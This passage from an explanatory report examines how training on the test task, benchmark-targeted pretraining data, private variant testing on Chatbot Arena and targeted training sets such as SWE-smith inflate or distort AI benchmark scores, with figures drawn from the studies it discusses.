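Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran their equal-practice comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, and GSM8K, which contains multi-step school mathematics problems. They consider these the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all highlighted their models' scores on both. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but the lead disappeared once every model had equal practice.

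### Newer models against older ones

The comparison covered 56 base models dating from March 2021 to June 2024, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant.

The researchers split the models at November 2023 because developers began reporting practices in late 2023 that may amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instructions with example answers to the pretraining text. StableLM 2's developer rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing many on benchmarks.

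To compare models fairly, the researchers had to allow for differences in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B come out close together, at about 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations, because the smaller model read 15 trillion tokens and the larger one only 2 trillion. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

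A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which scores start to rise above chance.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute beyond that point.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four options.

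C and α have different meanings here than in the first section's formula.

The lead, θ, was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both were statistically significant.

### The same practice for every model

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 problems from MetaMathQA and Orca-Math for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times. Even for the Pythia models, which had the least pretraining data, this added only 0.2% to the tokens they had trained on.

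After the practice, θ was within about half a point of zero on both benchmarks and no longer significant. The older models gained much more, often starting at random guessing and improving by over ten points. The newer models gained little, as we would expect if they had already practised.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether their fine-tuning settings happened to suit the older models. They tried five learning rates, which control how much each example changes a model, and gave each newer model the one that worked best for it. The older models kept their original rates. This moved the newer models' estimated lead on MMLU only from −0.5 to +0.5 points. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't restore the lead either.

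The result is less precise for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a second analysis, the researchers estimated that something other than practice accounted for −0.4 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Taking two standard errors either side, the MMLU data rule out a lead from something other than practice of more than about 1.4 points, while the GSM8K data are compatible with such a lead of about six points, a third of the original.

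### Making old models look new

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on one pass through the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. That makes sense, because every copy had practised but some of the newer models may not have.

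When both groups then received the full practice, the gap shrank to 0.6 points, so the method can remove a lead that is known to come from practice. The experiment did not directly test whether the method also removes leads that come from real ability, which would make it less useful. But models with more compute still scored higher after practice, and the formula then explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores.

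### Picking a letter

The researchers also worked out what the newer models had learned that helped them on MMLU. They used ARC, a benchmark of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense. Both usually use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options. Instead, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question.

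Suppose the question is which planet is the largest. In the cloze format, the model only has to assign "Jupiter" a higher probability than "Mars". In MMLU's format, the model is given four options and has to answer with the letter next to "Jupiter", which is an extra skill.

Newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag in the cloze format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After they trained every model on the MMLU training data, the gaps fell to 1.4 and 0.9 points and were not significant.

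Conversely, putting MMLU in the cloze format shrank the newer models' lead to under one point. So for the same compute, older models knew about as much as newer ones but were worse at multiple choice. This is the most convincing part of the study because it identifies the skill and shows that the lead appears and disappears with the format.

### Harder tests, including MATH

MMLU and GSM8K were old by June 2024, when Hugging Face, which hosts most openly available models, replaced them on its leaderboard with harder tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their comparison on five of the harder tests, using the same practice data. The table shows the newer models' lead before practice and the gap that remained afterwards, in percentage points.

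| Benchmark | Lead before practice | Gap after practice | Still significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA (expert knowledge) | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The leads on the harder tests look small partly because all the models did badly on them. On MATH Level 5, for example, a lead of 1.6 points was a tenth of the gap between the best and worst models' scores. Giving every model equal practice removed only about a fifth of that lead.

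The newer models may have kept their lead on MATH because they were better at hard mathematics, or because the practice problems were too unlike the test. MATH problems contain far more LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to write equations, than the practice problems did. MMLU-Pro also differed from the practice, because its questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, practice cut the newer models' lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. They made no similar correction for MATH, so either explanation is possible.

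### Fresh questions and contamination

Contamination is the more familiar explanation for suspicious math scores. Hugging Face's team gave it as a reason for changing the leaderboard, and noted that some fine-tuning datasets had included GSM8K.

In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI checked for contamination by writing GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Contamination or something like it had therefore inflated some scores, but it could not explain the leading models' high scores.

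Newer models also outscored older ones on GPQA and MuSR, which Hugging Face's team had chosen partly because contamination was unlikely. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was new. The lead on both nearly disappeared once every model had equal practice, which suggests it came from training on the test task rather than contamination.

The ARC and HellaSwag results also count against contamination as the main cause. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in the cloze format too. Almost all 56 models also came out after MMLU and GSM8K, so the older ones could have been trained on the test questions as well. This second argument is weaker because copies of a popular test spread over time, and a later model's training data is likely to contain more of them.

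### How much faster progress looked

To measure how equal practice affected apparent progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve through the best scores at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all 56. The area between the curves shows how much the newer models improved on the older models' best scores. Equal practice reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, removing at least four-fifths of the apparent progress per unit of compute.

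Equal practice also changed the models' rankings, unlike ImageNet's new test set. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21.

Practice also reduced the training compute that models needed to beat random guessing on MMLU. Without practice, the older models only started to do so at about 10²² operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, models with about a twentieth of that compute could do it. A benchmark on which small models all seem to be guessing may therefore be closer to being solved than their scores suggest.

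The first section's logistic formula can roughly convert these leads into time. If an older model scores 50% and the slope is again 4, a lead of 7.3 points corresponds to a targeting term, T, of 0.07 units, and a lead of 19.1 points to 0.20 units. If the best models gain 0.55 units a year, these values equal between one and a half and four and a half months of progress. The slope is an assumption and most of these models were far from the best, so the estimate suggests only that the effect is months rather than years.

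### Practice without a training set

Giving models equal practice requires suitable data, and the choice of data affects their scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, varied by over 16 points depending on the collection.

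They replaced the training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer. It makes 32 attempts at a time, and correct ones earn a reward. This teaches it what kind of answer the test expects.
2. The model practises on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. It again makes 32 attempts at each question, and those that agree with the most common answer earn a reward.

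Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at a question give the answer 12, and the rest are spread over many other numbers. The method treats 12 as correct and makes the model more likely to give it. If 12 is right, the model's accuracy on that question can rise from 44% to nearly 100% without anyone showing it the solution. If 12 is wrong, the model becomes more consistently wrong. The second stage therefore mainly makes a model more reliable at giving the answer it already gives most often.

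The first stage matters when the task is unfamiliar. Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a medical benchmark in which models diagnose patients from their records. When they skipped the first stage, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because matching its own answers always earned the reward.

Practising on the test questions could also cause overfitting, so several models practised on half of MATH500 and were tested on both halves. They did almost as well on the half they had not seen.

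### Base models that nearly caught up

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that various teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions beat the base model by 27.07 points on average. After all the models had practised, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern was similar for a smaller version of the model and across four mathematics benchmarks.

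DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent advantage after practice. It had been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that training on a strong model's solutions can add reasoning ability, whereas many other kinds of fine-tuning mostly make a model familiar with the task.

The results for a model based on Meta's Llama 3.2 show that a raw score can be misleading. The table compares this model with Oat-Zero-3B, a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

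| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score after practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | Base | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| MATH500 | Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | Base | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | Oat-Zero-3B | 14.7% | 12.5% |

The model could solve 40% of the problems after very little help, so it was not originally 80 times worse than its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model still kept part of its advantage, with gaps of 5.8 and 2.9 points remaining.

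Oat-Zero's scores also fell after practice, which points to a weakness in the comparison. Wang and Heckel took the scores before practice from other teams' papers but measured the scores after practice themselves, so differences in prompts or other test conditions may account for part of the change. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from 0.6% to 40.5%, but both make the figure of 27.07 points less exact.

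### Choosing pretraining data to match a benchmark

Both studies started with finished models whose training data was largely unknown. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) instead trained over 500 models from scratch and varied how closely their training data matched certain benchmarks. This makes it easier to tell what effect targeting had.

The researchers' method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, selects web pages that resemble a benchmark's questions. It converts the questions and a sample of 10 million documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A simple program learns to predict these scores and is used to score the whole collection. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of the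 text. They used questions from the benchmarks' training sets, not the test questions.

The researchers aimed one version at ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and another at 39 others. The usual alternative, DCLM-Baseline, filters web text for general quality. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as in their basic experiments.

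| How the data was selected | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| To match the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks produced an average 1.7 points higher than DCLM-Baseline's on those benchmarks and 2.1 points lower on the others. Anyone choosing among the three models by those ten alone would have picked the one with the lowest average on the others.

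To reach the same score on the targeted tests, the matched data needed only 55% as much compute as DCLM-Baseline with one collection of web text, and 40% as much with another. It needed 21% as much as unfiltered text. The comparisons with DCLM-Baseline probably understate the full effect of targeting, because its designers had also tried out possible filters on benchmarks.

Contamination did not explain the result. Removing text that overlapped with the test questions changed the average score by only 0.2 points, and selecting pages to match the test questions instead of the training questions made almost no difference.

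### Narrow targets and broad ones

How much other abilities suffered depended on how many benchmarks the researchers targeted. When they targeted only HellaSwag, the model scored 61.5% on it but 28.7% on MMLU, little better than guessing. When they targeted only MMLU, it scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. Some gains carried over to related tests. For example, data chosen to match ARC's easy questions also helped with its hard ones and with another science benchmark.

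Targeting many varied benchmarks worked better. The version that targeted the 39 others did at least as well as DCLM-Baseline on the ten standard tests, which it had not targeted. Going from one target benchmark to five made little difference, but scores on untargeted tests rose steadily as more were added. Broad targeting therefore raised general capability as well as scores on the targeted tests, so developers who target dozens of different benchmarks may end up with a generally better model even if they only want higher scores.

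Larger models also needed less selective data. The best percentage of text to keep rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. The researchers' formula for this percentage, 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is the number of operations, would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵. That is several hundred times the compute of the largest models they trained, so the forecast is unreliable. But if the trend continued, this way of targeting benchmarks would stop helping in very large training runs. The researchers did not check whether the gains remain after the training that follows pretraining.

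### Does practice teach or reveal?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better mainly because they had trained more on the test task. Older models caught up after training on 600,000 mathematics problems, but that training probably taught them some mathematics. If so, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was partly real mathematical skill, which they had learned earlier from similar problems.

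This objection is much weaker for MMLU. The practice questions came from other tests and, as Wang and Heckel note, are mostly reading comprehension, which is a poor way to learn the facts MMLU tests. The cloze results also show that older models could already recall those facts about as well as newer ones.

Wang and Heckel's method partly answers the objection for mathematics, because it supplies only one correct answer. A model must already have, in some form, whatever else it needs to solve the problems. Wang and Heckel also found that practice raised the correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91. If practice had only taught tricks for one test, the rankings should not have moved closer together.

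The fine-tuned models' advantage is still real, because a model that solves a problem every time is more useful than one that solves it in 14 of 32 attempts. Fine-tuning that produces this reliability improves the model for anyone who asks a question only once, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### What equal compute leaves out

The comparison between newer and older models holds compute fixed, so it does not measure progress from using more compute. After equal practice, scores on both MMLU and GSM8K still rose steadily with compute. A laboratory that trains a much larger model can therefore expect a real improvement, and such improvements must account for part of the speed at which benchmarks fall. Newer models also offered benefits at equal compute that did not come from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B roughly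 matches Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run.

The models were also small and open. The largest of those trained after November 2023 had 20 billion parameters, and Wang and Heckel's main results come from models with 7 billion or fewer. Outsiders can't give the leading closed models the same practice because that requires access to the models' parameters. Wang and Heckel also warn that their method does not suit programming, because two correct programs can look completely different, so a majority vote means little. They have not yet tried it on tasks that require many steps with tools, so neither study covers the kind of benchmark for which developers now buy training environments.

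Equal practice works as a comparison only if practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, newer models would keep their head start however much practice every model got. The results suggest it does stop helping on MMLU and GSM8K, which limits how much targeting can explain. Once every developer trains on multiple-choice questions, training on more of them won't make the next multiple-choice benchmark fall faster. But when a benchmark uses an unfamiliar kind of task, models start without that practice, so developers can gain many points quickly by supplying it. On Wang and Heckel's medical benchmark, for instance, practice raised the score of Google's MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86% without any new medical training data.

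## Private entries and selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, so developers have no fixed set of questions to practise on. University researchers launched it in 2023 and later ran it as LMArena. It now belongs to a company called Arena.

Chatbot Arena had collected about three million votes by spring 2025. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) called it the de facto standard for comparing AI models, but accused its operators of letting a few large developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result.

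### From votes to ratings

The share of votes a model wins is a poor measure of its quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method common in sports and online gaming. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The Arena finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts each strength β into a rating of 1000 + 173.7β. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. The method can also compare models that were never paired. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C 64% of the time.

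Ratings contain random error, with a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n votes against equally good opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model. Their ratings still differ by chance, and the developer publishes only the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the chance that all ten are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is. With φ as the bell curve, the largest error is on average

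s ∫ 10x φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54s

The published rating is therefore about 10 points too high after 3,000 votes for each variant, and 17 points too high after 1,000.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest-rated one is usually better liked as well as luckier. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Using that value and 3,000 votes per variant, the table shows the expected gain, in points, from publishing the highest-rated variant instead of one picked at random.

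| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if they differ | Part due to real differences | Part due to luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

When the variants differ, most of the gain comes from finding one that Arena users really prefer. This part of the gain remains as new votes gradually remove the part due to luck.

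### Who tested in private

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena's published records leave out private models, so the researchers also ran a script between January and March 2025 that collected 5,864 battles and asked the models who had trained them. The table shows the private variants they identified.

| Developer | Main leaderboard | Additional variants on the image leaderboard |
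| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Alibaba, Reka and StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

They found no private models from academic laboratories, but they could not tell who developed another 14 models. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models, so these three months may exaggerate how much more it usually tests than other developers do.

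Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Cohere's latest model ranked 19th at the time, according to the news site The Logic. The researchers disclosed this interest. Cohere's private variants in the table were part of their study.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain from private testing, but they report the result inconsistently. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. By the calculation above, the first figure requires ratings with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires one of 27 points.

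They also tried it on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is just large enough to suggest a real difference. A gap of that size would be typical if the ratings of such variants had a standard deviation of about 34 points, but a single pair is weak evidence.

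### Votes and prompts as training data

Developers also get data from the Arena. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt users send to it, while a developer whose model is hosted by another company could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Private variants increase a developer's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

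These prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Old prompts also show what users tend to ask about.

To measure the effect of training on such data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

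| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which would correspond to a gain of about 200 rating points if Arena users voted as GPT-4o did. Accuracy on MMLU did not improve, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it can't measure whether the model also got better at other open-ended writing. The experiment is good evidence of gains from training on the test task, but weaker evidence that those gains didn't transfer to other tasks.

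*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) says that the developers of Google's Gemma models had already started fine-tuning on Arena conversations to raise their ratings. The paper also tests how much it helps to match a judge's taste. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude each judge the copies. The Claude-trained copy won 49% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 61% when Claude judged. Changing only the judge raised its simulated rating from 996 to 1040.

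### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they could download did not seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

In a response quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the Arena and announced new rules.

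The high rating belonged to a model that the public could not use, so it gave the wrong impression of the one Meta had released. More votes would not have corrected that impression, and neither luck nor private testing is needed to explain it.

### The operators' reply

Arena accepted some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations but disputed six of their claims. It objected mainly to the simulated gain of 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' ratings themselves. Arena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and the gain fell towards zero as new votes came in. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, so Arena is right that luck alone adds little.

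Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the researchers confused luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The second argument is reasonable if the variant Arena users prefer is also better for other purposes. But Singh and colleagues point out that developers often have several candidates that are good at different things, and a lead on the Arena can decide which one they release. Choosing a model this way is a form of targeting, even if the rating is accurate.

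Arena also said, correctly, that the ratings of the two identical copies were within the margin of error. The official rank takes these margins into account because it is based on how many models are clearly better, so a few lucky points may leave a model's rank unchanged.

On favouritism, the operators said that they had published their rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. They also said that they had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, they promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the rule had not been clear to all developers.

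They also disputed the share of open models, giving 40.9% where Singh and colleagues had 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only models with fully open-source licences. Adding models whose parameters anyone can download under more restrictive terms brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

Finally, Arena objected that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the fine-tuning experiment did not measure gains on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models and may not hold for one trained to do well on prompts like these, so the 200-point estimate is very uncertain.

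### New rules and the Arena in late 2026

After the dispute, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. If a variant already has 3,000 votes and Arena combines them with the 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the lucky gain will remain, or about 6 of the 10 points in the earlier example.

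Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, deals more directly with the Llama 4 problem. Developers must confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also removes any model that the developer has not released within two weeks of the rating's publication.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. LMArena instead explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and shared the results for unreleased models only with their developers. Wider access to private testing makes the competition between developers fairer, but they can still choose which result the public sees.

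The Arena was still active in October 2026, when its *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded new entries from Meta on the text and web-development leaderboards. It now also ranks AI agents. One of the agent scores depends on an AI judge that decides whether a failed command was the agent's mistake, so the Arena no longer relies only on users' votes.

The investment research firm Sacra notes in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that laboratories on the public leaderboard also pay Arena for private evaluations. This gives Arena a financial reason to keep these customers happy, though Sacra doesn't show that payment has changed any ranking.

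### A leaderboard as an election

Many other leaderboards combine scores from separate datasets instead of users' votes. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat such a leaderboard as an election in which each dataset is a voter and each model is a candidate. Training on a dataset's test items is then like bribing a voter to rank a candidate higher. They calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train on to take first place.

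If the leaderboard averages the scores, the developer should start with the datasets on which its model has the most to gain. Suppose the leader averages 70% on 57 datasets and the developer's model averages 60%. To pass the leader, the model must gain more than 570 percentage points in total. If it averages 40% on its ten worst datasets, training on those could add up to 600 points and put it first.

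A leaderboard can instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. Even a huge gain on one dataset then raises a model's score only through the rivals it overtakes there. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need under four rules, on MMLU's 57 subjects and on the 24 tasks of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

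| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of datasets against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks, but a model's position can change when other models join or leave the comparison. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the optimal set of datasets for manipulating a ranking under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since they solved the cases above exactly with standard software.

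These numbers assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% without lowering its other scores. Real training would usually achieve less, so a developer would need more datasets. But the median model starts far from first place, and some strong models need only a few datasets. Under simple averaging, 14% of the MMLU models could reach the top by training on five subjects or fewer.

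Gordienko and colleagues did not analyse the Arena. Its ratings come from pairwise wins on a huge variety of prompts, so cheating on a few topics would do little to raise a model's rating. But a friendlier or more detailed style can win votes on thousands of unrelated prompts. Their model of separate datasets doesn't cover this effect.

### Higher rank or faster progress

An Arena rating compares models only with each other, so it has no ceiling like the 100% on an ordinary test. In the first section's terms, a vote between two models depends on the difference between their values of C + T. If two rivals benefit equally from targeting, T cancels out and their order is correct, but if only one benefits, its rank is too high.

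Even when two rivals target the Arena equally, their ratings can exaggerate progress over time, because both pull ahead of older models whose developers had less Arena data. Changes in the prompts and in which models receive votes also make comparisons with old models unreliable. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models were receiving few or no new votes, so their ratings mostly reflected older prompts. When the researchers simulated four models whose tasks changed over time, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

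Choosing the best of several variants can make a benchmark with a fixed ceiling appear to fall sooner. On a test with 89 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best of ten variants that each have a true score of 84% would score about 90% on average. Under the first section's assumptions of α = 4 and 0.55 units of progress a year, models would seem to reach 90% about three months early. This is an upper estimate because it treats the variants' results as independent, but similar models tend to fail the same tasks.

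Testing more variants would add little, since going from ten to 100 only raises the expected maximum from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations. If developers test a similar number for every new benchmark, the effect stays constant and can't explain why benchmark lifetimes keep shrinking. Training on Arena data has no such built-in limit, and developers collect more of that data every month.

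## SWE-bench and training tasks built to resemble it

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Models had little practice with this kind of task then, but researchers have since built more than 200,000 similar training tasks. Much of this work is public, so we can compare how the training affected scores on SWE-bench and on other coding tests.

### How a SWE-bench task works

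Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution submits the changed code as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the repository if they approve.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

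The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Fail-to-pass tests check that the patch solves the problem, and pass-to-pass tests check that the rest of the software still works. The model can't see the tests used for scoring, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them. The original programmers changed 33 lines on average, in projects of about 438,000 lines, so a large part of the task is finding where to make the change.

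### From 2% to 81%

Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best score in the first SWE-bench paper, solving 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose which files Claude saw, and Claude had to write the patch without running any code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human programmer had changed, it solved 4.8%, so the set-up was responsible for part of the low score.

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from SWE-bench. Three experts had reviewed each task to screen out vague descriptions and unfair tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scores on Verified are not directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

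Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 33.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the harness SWE-agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 58.2% with a version of the same harness. The record was 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Better harnesses contributed to this rise. GPT-4o scored 23.0% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed series of steps. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved two newer models' scores by up to 11 and 15 percentage points. It also upgraded its own harness significantly in February 2026, so its scores from before and after are hard to compare (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

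### Fifty thousand practice tasks for $1,360

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench along with 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other projects for training. But most early training collections were either small or had no working environment in which a model could test its patch.

Several of SWE-bench's creators removed this bottleneck. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, started with working software and broke it:

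1. An AI agent installs a project and runs its tests. A person then spends about eight minutes checking the installation and writing a short program to read the test results.
2. Language models and simple programs add bugs. They rewrite a function, change an operator, undo an old pull request or combine several bugs.
3. The researchers run the project's tests and keep a bug only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass. About half of the bugs meet this condition.
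4. A language model writes an issue describing the bug, using a real problem description from Verified as a model for the style.

The new method produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, none of which are among the 12 in SWE-bench. It cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. For the web framework Flask, it produced 267 tasks in under an hour, while SWE-bench's original method had taken an estimated 38 hours of work to produce 11.

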